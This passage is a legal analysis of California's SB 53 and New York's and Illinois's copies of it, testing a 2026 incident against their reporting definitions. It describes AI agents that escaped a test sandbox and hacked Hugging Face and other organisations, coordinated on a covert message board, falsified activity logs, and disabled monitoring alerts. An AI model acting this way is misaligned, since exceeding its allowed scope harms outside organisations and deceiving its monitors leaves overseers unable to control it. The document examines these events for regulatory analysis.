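The employee may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the employee monthly updates. If an employee sues and shows that whistleblowing contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. These protections are strong for the people they cover, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies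 for them.

### Incident reports

These are the main statute's four categories of critical safety incident, with the harm that each requires.

| Event | Harm required | Role of "catastrophic risk" |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or steals them | Death or bodily injury | None |
| A catastrophic risk materializes | Yes, but the statute gives no separate figure | Defines the category |
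| The developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | None |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this | None | The deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |

Stolen weights or loss of control must be reported if even one person is injured, however slightly. The 50-person threshold does not apply. Property damage alone is not enough. If a frontier model escaped its developer's control and destroyed $900 million in property without hurting anyone, the developer would not have to report it unless the model had also deceived the developer in the way the statute describes. If the damage were $1.1 billion, the developer would have to report the event as a catastrophic risk that had materialized.

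That category covers "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", but it isn't clear whether the harm has to exceed the figures in the definition. On one reading, the chemical weapon that injured 45 people but could have injured 200 falls outside the category, because the catastrophic risk never materialized. On another, the developer must report the attack, because it was foreseen, it happened and it caused harm. The first reading fits the wording better, since the definition requires a risk of harm to more than 50 people. A cautious developer might still report the attack.

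The deception category applies only when a model deceives its own developer, so lying to a customer does not count. The model must do so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, which excludes a model that breaks through a control openly. The deception must also "demonstrate" a material increase in catastrophic risk, but the statute does not specify a baseline for measuring the increase. A developer could argue that a lie about deleted files is not evidence of greater risk from weapons or large cyberattacks. Someone else could argue that any model able to deceive its monitors has become more dangerous in general.

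Developers must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of "discovering" it. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 does not start that period when a developer only has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred. If thieves copy a model's weights in March and the developer learns in June that someone used them to injure a person, the 15 days probably start in June, because the theft alone was not a critical safety incident.

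If a critical safety incident poses an "imminent risk of death or serious physical injury", the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or another public safety agency, within 24 hours. This deadline covers only events that are already critical safety incidents. If a developer learns that thieves plan to use its stolen model in an attack tomorrow, but nobody has been hurt so far, the deadline does not apply, though other laws may require a warning. It would apply if the theft had already led to one injury and more were likely, or if the danger came from model deception that qualifies as a critical safety incident.

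The contents of a report are brief. As Counsel Stack's copy of the reporting section shows, the state's reporting form must ask for four things:

- the date of the incident;
- why it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a "short and plain statement" describing it;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

The list does not include the cause, the model's test results or the steps the developer has taken to prevent a repeat. A developer that learns more later may file an amended report, but the section does not require one. Members of the public can also report incidents, through the portal described on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. Cal OES must review reports from developers and may review those from the public.

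Incident reports, internal-use assessments and whistleblower reports are exempt from California's public records law. The attorney general or Cal OES may share incident and whistleblower reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security. From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must also produce a yearly report of anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed.

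Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting standards, which a developer may then choose to follow instead of the state reporting procedure. A developer that makes this choice but fails to meet the federal standard would violate the California chapter.

A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish basic transparency reports, but the chapter sets no civil penalty for failing to do so. If a large developer fails to report an incident that caused just over $1 billion in damage, the maximum penalty is about a thousandth of the damage. The statute does not specify whether a report that is 30 days late counts as one violation or 30.

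### Compliance since January 2026

In February 2026, about a month after the law took effect, an AI watchdog group called the Midas Project made the first public allegation of a violation. Nobody had been hurt, but the group claimed that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own framework. OpenAI had classed the model as a "high" cybersecurity risk. According to Nolan, the framework called for special safeguards for such models against behavior such as deception and sabotage of safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place.

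OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". It argued that the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and acknowledged having no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project said an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

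The dispute is about what OpenAI promised, and it would be much the same if the statutory threshold were 10 people or 500. The exception for reasonable, good-faith statements could protect OpenAI if it described its compliance wrongly, but there is no similar exception for failing to follow the framework. If the Midas Project's reading of the framework is correct, OpenAI's sincere belief in another reading would not by itself be a defense to that failure. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

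After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena around the end of that month. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes broader monitoring of the AI industry's compliance with California laws. It names laws on companion chatbots and chatbot-enabled toys, but not SB 53. OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing information about the incident and the steps it had taken (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

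Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, in what Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* calls the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks. He did not present the case as an enforcement action under SB 53. The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The state could still base an argument on SB 53, because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" business practices and a breach of another statute can be one.

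The choice of law affects what the state can win. The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. It would have to prove 400 violations against one defendant to match a single maximum penalty under SB 53. But it is also asking the court to order changes in OpenAI's conduct and make the company give up profits from the alleged misconduct, while SB 53's penalty section provides only for civil penalties.

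The complaint accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how safely it tests its models and of failing to comply with its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not confirmed cyberattacks. They are also not necessarily missed reports under SB 53, because a loss of control that injures nobody is reportable only if it also involves qualifying deception or causes more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

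Bonta's office says the full extent of the problem is unknown because OpenAI has not answered its "detailed questions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI disputes that it is secretive. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), its spokesperson cited the technical and independent reports the company has published and said the lawsuit singles out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab has identified. No court had ruled on the claims when the suit was filed.

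The number of incidents developers have reported under SB 53 is not public. Cal OES gives no count on its portal page, and the public cannot obtain the reports through a records request. The absence of known reports could mean that few events qualified, that developers failed to report some, or that the reports are confidential. The anonymized yearly reports due from January 2027 may show how many incidents the office has reviewed, but they may not show which companies reported them.

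## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026, tested against California's definition

SB 53 had been in force for a little over six months when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's computers during a test. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face announced that it had detected an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out a long task without step-by-step instructions. On July 21, OpenAI announced that the intrusion came from a combination of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

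To measure how well the models could hack, OpenAI ran them in a closed test environment and switched off the safety filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The models got out, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems, where, by OpenAI's account, they were looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to leave the test environment or attack a real company.

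The California Attorney General's Office said in a complaint filed in November that the attack lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI claims it did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it about the attack. The public accounts mention no injuries. John Lindsay, who leads strategic security engagement at OpenAI, told state legislators in August that the company had found no evidence of broad access to Hugging Face customers' data (hearing transcript, CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026).

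### The three categories that require harm

SB 53 has four categories of critical safety incident. Arnold and Llerena applied them to the breach in July and found that three did not fit, because each requires harm that had not happened. The table follows their analysis and assumes that both models were trained with more than 10^26 operations.

| Category | What fits | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
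| Access to or theft of model weights | Little, since no public account describes stolen weights | A death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk that materializes | An unsupervised cyberattack, and a model that evades its developer's control | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
| Loss of control | OpenAI lost control of the agents | A death or bodily injury |
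| Deception of the developer | Disputed | Possibly the deception itself, and a material increase in catastrophic risk |

The breach matches much of the definition of catastrophic risk. It arose through two of the listed pathways, and an attack on one company over two and a half days looks like a single incident. But the damage was far below the $1 billion threshold. Nvidia agreed in September to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. To pass the threshold at Hugging Face alone, the agents would have had to destroy property worth about a thirteenth of the company's price.

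The loss-of-control category has a much lower threshold, but only for injuries. If the attack had disabled an alarm and one technician had broken a finger as a result, OpenAI would have had to report the incident, even though the agents' behavior would have been the same.

### Deception, and the claim that the law excludes evaluations

California's law excludes evaluations only in its deception category, and only those "designed to elicit this behavior". If a model injures someone during a test, the developer can still have to report a loss of control. KQED's report that the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running" is therefore too broad, as is Mission Local's description of the reporting duty as limited to incidents that happen outside an evaluation.

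OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can carry out cyberattacks in a controlled setting. Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably falls outside the exclusion, because ExploitGym was not designed to make models deceive OpenAI or attack a real company. It would be a weak response for OpenAI to say that a hacking test is designed to elicit deception because hacking usually involves it. The category concerns deception of the developer, and the test called for attacks on practice targets.

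The exclusion makes more sense for a test like one KQED describes from April, when an early Mythos model from Anthropic escaped its isolated system because a researcher had asked it to try. If the researcher had also asked the model to hide its escape from Anthropic's monitors, any deception would have been part of the test, and the state would have learned little from a report.

The other parts of the deception category were harder to judge in July. Arnold and Llerena wrote that the agents had arguably deceived OpenAI by getting around its restrictions and trying to pass its test with stolen information, but that they might simply have used every available means to solve the task. There was no public information about whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

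Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, made a related objection. Common Dreams quotes her arguing that describing the breach with terms such as "rogue" and "loss of human control" confuses autonomy with a faulty reward function, the scoring rule that determines which behavior a model learns. If she is right, saying that the agents rebelled may be misleading. But a model can learn to produce false records because they earn a higher score, and the statute refers to "deceptive techniques" without requiring malice. It does require that the model use them "to subvert" controls or monitoring, so purpose still matters.

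Arnold and Llerena considered the last condition, a material increase in catastrophic risk, the hardest to meet. Greater hacking ability makes a model's actions potentially more serious, but so do most improvements in capability. They also considered this breach, which caused limited financial harm, far from an event that kills dozens of people. The counterargument is that the condition concerns increased risk, so the harm need not have happened yet. A model that carries out an unsupervised cyberattack has already done one of the things the statute lists, and it could attack a hospital next.

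### The August 10 hearing

Cal OES is the office that receives incident reports. At a joint hearing on AI and cybersecurity on August 10, its deputy director for homeland security, Jonathan Snow, told two Assembly committees that the breach "did not meet the threshold". If the breach had been a critical safety incident and OpenAI had discovered it by July 21, the 15-day reporting period would have ended by August 5.

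The word "threshold" fits the three categories that require harm. The deception category has no threshold of injury or damage, so Snow's remark doesn't show how the office had analyzed that category. He was testifying at a hearing, and the attorney general could take a different view, since only the attorney general can sue a developer for a penalty.

An office spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a fair description of the law. A theft of customer passwords from OpenAI, for example, would involve an AI company but have nothing to do with how dangerous its models are. In the Hugging Face breach, however, the models themselves carried out the attack, so the spokesperson's statement doesn't explain why the breach fell outside the law. The governor's office told Mission Local that the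 state designed SB 53 to be updated as threats change.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly privacy committee, was more critical. She said it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53" and that the law seemed to leave "gaping holes" in what the state could learn about a serious cyberattack that did less than $1 billion in damage. She described loss of control as requiring a foreseeable risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. This mixes up two categories, because a loss of control is reportable after a single injury. Her main point still holds, because a very costly attack that injures nobody can go unreported.

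Her doubt about compliance is harder to assess. She said that no company had met "the thresholds in the legislation" when it passed. She did not specify which thresholds, but Mission Local took her to mean those for incident reports. If so, the absence of reports at that time is not evidence either way about compliance. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, had told Fortune (2026) in February that the law required little, since a company could choose its own safety plan and then had to be honest about it and follow it. He still believed that OpenAI had failed to meet that requirement.

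Bauer-Kahan asked the two companies at the hearing who should be liable when a model attacks without a human attacker. Kyla Guru, Anthropic's cyber threats policy manager, said she worked on the technical side, but she asked whether the law's threshold should now be lower.

### What the August 26 report changes

Sixteen days after the hearing, OpenAI published its own investigation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, an AI research group, published an independent report on the agents' behavior. KALW's *Lawmakers demand more safeguards on OpenAI, following cyber attack* (2026) describes METR's finding that agents used a covert message board to discuss how to pass security tests. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found the board, about 700 joined the attack, and agents falsified parts of their activity logs.

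Lindsay had already told legislators on August 10 that the agents had "created an improvised way to pass information between evaluation runs". Agents can use an unapproved channel without deceiving anyone, although keeping it secret would help them avoid monitoring.

The falsified logs are better evidence of deception. Developers use logs to check what a model did, so a false entry misleads the people or software doing the checking. Arnold and Llerena lacked this kind of information when they wrote in July, and it probably satisfies the statute's requirement of "deceptive techniques". OpenAI could still argue that the false entries were meant to fool the software that scored the test, and that such software is neither a control nor a form of monitoring. That argument would depend on which logs the agents changed and who used them.

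The investigation was too limited to answer every such question. OpenAI restricted METR and Redwood to the 18 days from June 26 through July 13, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. That makes it harder to tell whether the agents got around OpenAI's monitoring or whether the monitoring was too weak to notice them. Weak monitoring might not help OpenAI legally, since a model can use deception "to subvert" monitoring even if nobody is paying attention.

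The risk condition remains the main obstacle. The report strengthens the case that the breach met it, because hundreds of agents that secretly coordinate and falsify records could do much more damage than one agent that leaves accurate records. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". In a statement quoted by the Los Angeles Times, it said the attack was evidence that agents without proper safeguards can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". The attorney general could use those words against the company, although "dangerous" does not mean "catastrophic" in the legal sense.

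Lindsay gave legislators the best argument on the other side. He said that three unusual conditions together made the breach possible: the improvised channel, a highly persistent internal model, and hacking tests with reduced safeguards. He also said that OpenAI does not normally deploy models this way. If the danger existed only in that test environment, and OpenAI has since rebuilt the environment, the deception may reveal little about the risk of a catastrophe. But SB 53 covers risks from developing and storing a model as well as from deploying it, so a danger confined to internal testing can still count.

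On balance, Snow's conclusion was easier to defend on August 10 than after August 26. The new findings probably settle whether the agents used deception, but leave open whether the deception showed a material increase in catastrophic risk. Under the July 2025 draft, which had no such risk condition, the falsified logs alone would probably have made the breach reportable.

Press coverage through mid-November mentions no official publicly revisiting Snow's conclusion. The spokesperson's defense of the law appeared in an article that also covered METR's findings, so the office was still defending its position after the report came out. Legislators could also have asked about it on October 27, at the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's hearing on how the law was working, *Outcomes Review Hearing of SB 53 (Wiener) Statutes of 2025*.

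OpenAI may also have filed a report without the public knowing, because incident reports are confidential. The deadline would be uncertain too. If the falsified logs made the breach a critical safety incident, the 15-day reporting period might run from the day OpenAI discovered them. Even if that was as late as August 26, the period would have ended on September 10.

A later discovery may fit the deception category better. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in October that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If the agents did this during ordinary work, the exclusion for evaluations would not apply. OpenAI would still have to judge whether the behavior showed a material increase in catastrophic risk and whether the agents had used deception, since a model can switch off a monitor openly.

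### Would SB 1047 have covered the breach?

Senator Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach because it had several triggers. Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53 and was running for Congress at the time, so he had an interest in defending the vetoed bill. His claim is reasonable given the text of SB 1047, as a comparison with SB 53's deception category shows.

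| | SB 53, deception category | SB 1047, "artificial intelligence safety incident" |
|---|---|---|
| What must happen | A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | A model acts on its own and not at a user's request, or important controls fail, among other routes |
| Tests | Excluded if designed to elicit the deception | No exception |
| Required effect on risk | "Materially increased catastrophic risk" | "Demonstrably increases the risk" of critical harm |
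| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from learning of the incident or having enough facts to reasonably believe it occurred |
| Recipient | Cal OES | Attorney general |

The breach fits two of SB 1047's routes. First, the models acted on their own when they attacked Hugging Face, since OpenAI had asked them to attack test targets. Second, the controls meant to keep them inside the test environment failed. Neither route would have required anyone to prove deception or argue about the purpose of the evaluation.

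OpenAI could still have made the same argument as under SB 53, that a small breach during an unusual test doesn't demonstrate a greater risk of critical harm. That argument would have been weaker under SB 1047, which did not require the increase in risk to be "material" and set a dollar threshold half as high. Wiener is probably right, but the bill's text leaves some doubt.

Coverage under SB 1047 would have changed little about what the state knew in late July, because OpenAI would have had until July 24 to tell the attorney general about an event it announced publicly on July 21. The bill might have mattered more in May and June. Bonta alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped the test environment and were misusing other companies' resources. Since a reasonable belief was enough to start SB 1047's deadline, the state might have argued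 that OpenAI had to report those signs before the attack on Hugging Face. Whether those events "demonstrably" raised the risk of critical harm would depend on details that are not public.

According to the California Legislature, SB 1047 would also have protected employees who gave the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner information suggesting that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

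Nathan Calvin of Encode, a supporter of the bill, told Mission Local that it would have required companies to do more to prevent such incidents and would have let the state start setting up mandatory audits. An auditor might have noticed weaknesses in the test environment or might have checked only that OpenAI followed its own procedures, and the bill's text is not enough to determine which.

### What OpenAI disclosed without a duty to report

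If Snow was right, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the breach to the state. The law did not require a public announcement under any reading, but OpenAI made one on July 21. It named GPT-5.6 Sol, acknowledged the reduced safeguards, said what kind of test it had been running and called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident". That is more than SB 53 requires its brief reporting form to cover. A day earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code.

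OpenAI continued to release information over the following months. It brought in METR, Redwood and the security company CrowdStrike to investigate. By the end of September it had notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents, according to Infobae's *OpenAI enfrenta una nueva citación judicial por los riesgos cibernéticos* (2026). It was also searching about 50 petabytes of training and test data for further incidents. The search cost more than $500,000 a day, and OpenAI expected that it could take months. OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, CBS News reported.

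These disclosures were much more useful than the minimum report under SB 53 would have been, but OpenAI chose which days METR and Redwood could examine and which questions they would not address. According to Mission Local, Reuters tied OpenAI in September to a previously undisclosed incident from May in which agents hijacked a German website. Arnold and Llerena point out that a company that volunteers information attracts more scrutiny than one that stays quiet, which gives other companies a reason to disclose less.

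The state may have learned more through SB 53's internal-use summaries. If OpenAI assessed the catastrophic risk of using these models internally after the breach, it would have had to send the state a summary of that assessment. This duty doesn't depend on injury or deception. The summaries are confidential, so the public can't see whether OpenAI mentioned Hugging Face in them.

### Similar incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

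OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Guru told legislators that the company reviewed about 141,000 test logs and found three cases of its models entering real organizations' systems. An outside company running the tests had left an internet connection open by mistake, while Anthropic's instructions told the model it had no internet access. The real organizations had names very similar to those of the tests' invented targets. Guru said no customer data was affected.

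Anthropic's cases fit SB 53 even less well than OpenAI's. Nobody was hurt, and according to Guru, the models did not break out of the test environment or deceive Anthropic. Guru said the models believed they were still inside the exercise, though she also said the model had realized it had internet access. If her account is accurate, the cases don't meet the first condition of the deception category, so there is no need to decide whether catastrophic risk had increased. Yet, much as at Hugging Face, someone else's AI model had entered the three organizations' systems without permission.

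Meta disclosed a similar breach within days of OpenAI's, and neither it nor Anthropic's cases triggered the California law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The article also reports that OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53. A Google model also entered another company's systems during testing, according to *Kalifornien verklagt OpenAI wegen Hacking-Attacken*, from the Swiss news agency AWP. Less is publicly known about the Meta and Google incidents, so it is harder to judge whether either involved deception. KQED observed in July, before Meta's disclosure, that other developers' silence did not mean they had no such incidents.

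### The attorney general's investigation

In the investigation that led to his November lawsuit, Attorney General Bonta asked OpenAI for much more information than an incident report would have contained, without having to show that the breach was a critical safety incident.

*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), a press release from the California Attorney General's office, comes close to that term when it refers to "critical cyber safety incidents at multiple frontier AI labs". The phrase appears in a description of a letter to Congress, and nothing suggests that the office meant it as a finding under SB 53.

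The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with a "smattering" of public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties. *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Bonta also said the company failed to provide detailed information about dozens of other incidents. The complaint describes attacks on code databases, public information websites, and foreign government databases with sensitive health information. IBTimes UK reports that the complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, a month before the Hugging Face attack.

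Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. This argument could also matter under SB 53, which counts a risk as catastrophic only if it is foreseeable. If a court agreed with him, OpenAI would find it harder to claim that it had no reason to assess the risk of its models attacking outside companies. But Bonta would still need to show that OpenAI could have foreseen an attack severe enough to pass the statutory threshold.

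He also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. If those policies are part of the framework that SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow, the way it ran the test could have violated the law, even if Snow was right that OpenAI had no incident to report.

The attorneys general of 15 states, led by Brenna Bird of Iowa, have also asked OpenAI for information about the breach. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI developers over the dangers their technology may pose to consumers.

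## New York and Illinois adopt California's wording

New York and Illinois have both copied California's definition of catastrophic risk and its four categories of critical safety incident, so if the Hugging Face breach happened again in 2027, they would probably classify it the same way California does. New York nearly enforced a different definition, because the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 used wording much closer to California's vetoed SB 1047.

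Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act or replace its whole text with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). After compromising with the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, she signed the original act on December 19, 2025, on the understanding that legislators would pass a second bill to rewrite it. She signed that amendment on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

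### "Critical harm" in the first version

In the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), critical harm meant the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property". A large developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model had to have "caused or materially enabled" the harm through one of two pathways:

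- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- conduct by a model, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it, or would amount to soliciting or aiding such a crime.

The act added three conditions when a human attacker inflicted the harm. The developer's activities had to be a substantial factor, the attack had to be foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities, and the harm had to be one that better design, security or safety measures could reasonably have prevented or reduced. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* misstates the last condition as a requirement that the harm could not have been prevented, and omits that the conditions applied only when a human intervened.

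The act banned large developers from deploying a frontier model if this would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". "Deploy" included a developer's own use of the model, except for purposes such as training and evaluation, so the ban would have covered some internal use. The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

### What the amendment changed

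The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the text of the amendment, repealed all of this and substituted California's definition.

| | First version | Amended version |
|---|---|---|
| Term | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk |
| Casualties | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Damage | At least $1 billion in "rights in money or property" | More than $1 billion in property, not counting lost share value |
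| Pathways | Weapons; unsupervised crimes of many kinds | Expert-level help with weapons; unsupervised cyberattacks and four kinds of crime; evasion of control |
| Single-incident rule | No | Yes |
| Ban on risky deployment | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The amended definition covers some events that the first did not, most clearly an unsupervised cyberattack that seriously injures 70 people. It also covers a chemical attack, carried out with a model's expert help, that injures 150 people even though the developer took every reasonable precaution. The first version would have excluded that attack because the developer could not reasonably have prevented it. The new pathway for evasion of control also covers accidents. If a model running a water plant blocks its operators from switching it off and then makes an ordinary mistake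 that poisons 150 people, the event is covered because the model has evaded its user's control, even though the mistake might not be a crime.

The first definition was broader in other ways. It would have covered arson by an unsupervised model, which California's list of crimes leaves out. It had no single-incident rule, so losses from several related attacks could have counted together. It also did not exclude lost share value, so a state lawyer could at least have argued that a $3 billion fall in a company's shares damaged "rights in money".

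The amendment narrowed incident reporting much more clearly. The first version covered any "safety incident", which included critical harm and four kinds of warning sign much like those in SB 1047, such as a model acting on its own or a critical failure of controls. A warning sign was reportable if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even if no one had been hurt. The amended law copies California's categories, three of which require harm. Those categories are broader in one respect, because a loss of control that injures a single person is reportable without evidence of increased risk.

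The first version of New York's act was due to take effect in March 2026, 90 days after becoming law and about four months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The agents acted on their own and OpenAI's controls failed, so the breach fits two of the four warning signs. OpenAI could have argued, as it could have under SB 1047, that the breach was not demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. But if that argument had failed, and the models were operating at least partly in New York as the act required, OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report the breach to the state.

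### The wording on evasion of control

The enacted text of the amended act describes the evasion pathway as "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", the same wording as California's. Mondaq's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), adds "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", but that phrase comes from the deception category of critical safety incident.

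Adding them to the definition would make it circular, because a catastrophic risk would then require an increase in catastrophic risk. It would also give developers an excuse to leave some escapes out of their risk assessments. Under the actual text, a developer must consider any escape that could foreseeably cause harm above the severity thresholds.

### What still differs from California

New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and the period can start sooner. It begins when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. Suppose that on a Monday a developer finds good evidence that its escaped model injured a hospital patient, but expects its investigation to take two more weeks. In New York, the report would be due by Thursday. In California,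 the developer could argue that it had not yet "discovered" the incident.

The reports go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office in the Department of Financial Services (DFS), the state's regulator of banks and insurers. Large frontier developers must register with DIGIT, name their main owners and share the cost of running the program. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. This requirement is the closest remaining provision to the deployment ban, but a company can meet it by filing paperwork and paying fees, however dangerous its model is.

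Developers also need the office's agreement to send summaries of internal-use risk less often than every three months, whereas in California they only have to notify Cal OES. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that DFS guidance sets quarterly deadlines. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a new state research center at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review published frameworks.

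### Whether New York could widen reporting by regulation

New York's office can adopt rules to implement the act, whereas California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to definitions. The New York office also "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if it finds that they would help safety and transparency. The act's non-exhaustive examples include information about what happens after a critical safety incident.

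The office cannot change the figure of 50 people or add a pathway, because the statute sets both, but it might not need to. A rule could require developers to report every case in which a model escapes its test environment, without calling the escape a critical safety incident. Such a rule has support in the legislature's finding that reporting should let the government monitor new capabilities that "may pose a threat to the public".

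A developer would have good arguments against it. Permission to "consider" requirements may not include the power to impose them, and the examples mostly concern documents or incidents that the act already covers. The legislature also removed a list of warning signs that was in the first version, so a court might conclude that the office was restoring by regulation what lawmakers had taken out.

Rules requiring more detail about incidents already covered seem likely to withstand a legal challenge. For example, the office could require a developer to explain the cause of an incident, which the basic report doesn't include. A rule on escapes that injure nobody is plausible but would probably be challenged in court. Even if it survived, its enforcement could be uncertain, because the attorney general can seek penalties from a large developer that fails to transmit a document required "under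 this article", and the developer could dispute whether that phrase includes documents required only by regulation.

### Illinois and the auditor's task

The Illinois Senate passed Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) by 52 to 5 and the House passed it by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The governor signed the bill on July 6, 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's incident categories and definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word.

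At the signing, the House sponsor, Daniel Didech, argued that the state needed the law because there had already been an "AI-inspired mass shooting" and an attack on a municipal water and drainage utility that used AI systems (Capitol News Illinois, 2026). Neither example fits the definition well. A shooting by a person who got ideas from a chatbot involves none of the listed pathways. An attack on a utility counts only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight and could foreseeably have caused enough harm, and "used" suggests that a person was in charge.

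The main addition in Illinois is a yearly independent audit of large frontier developers, starting in January 2028. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
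| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Incident report due | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a reasonable belief | 72 hours after a reasonable belief |
| Report goes to | Cal OES | DFS | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly |
| Special whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
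| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The audit covers the section of the act on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. An auditor would therefore check whether the framework has thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and whether the developer ran the assessments it promised and summarized the results. If a framework covered weapons and cyberattacks but not evasion of control, the auditor could report that it omitted part of the definition. An auditor would also have to examine questions like the disputed one of whether OpenAI followed its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and would have access to unredacted documents that the Midas Project didn't have.

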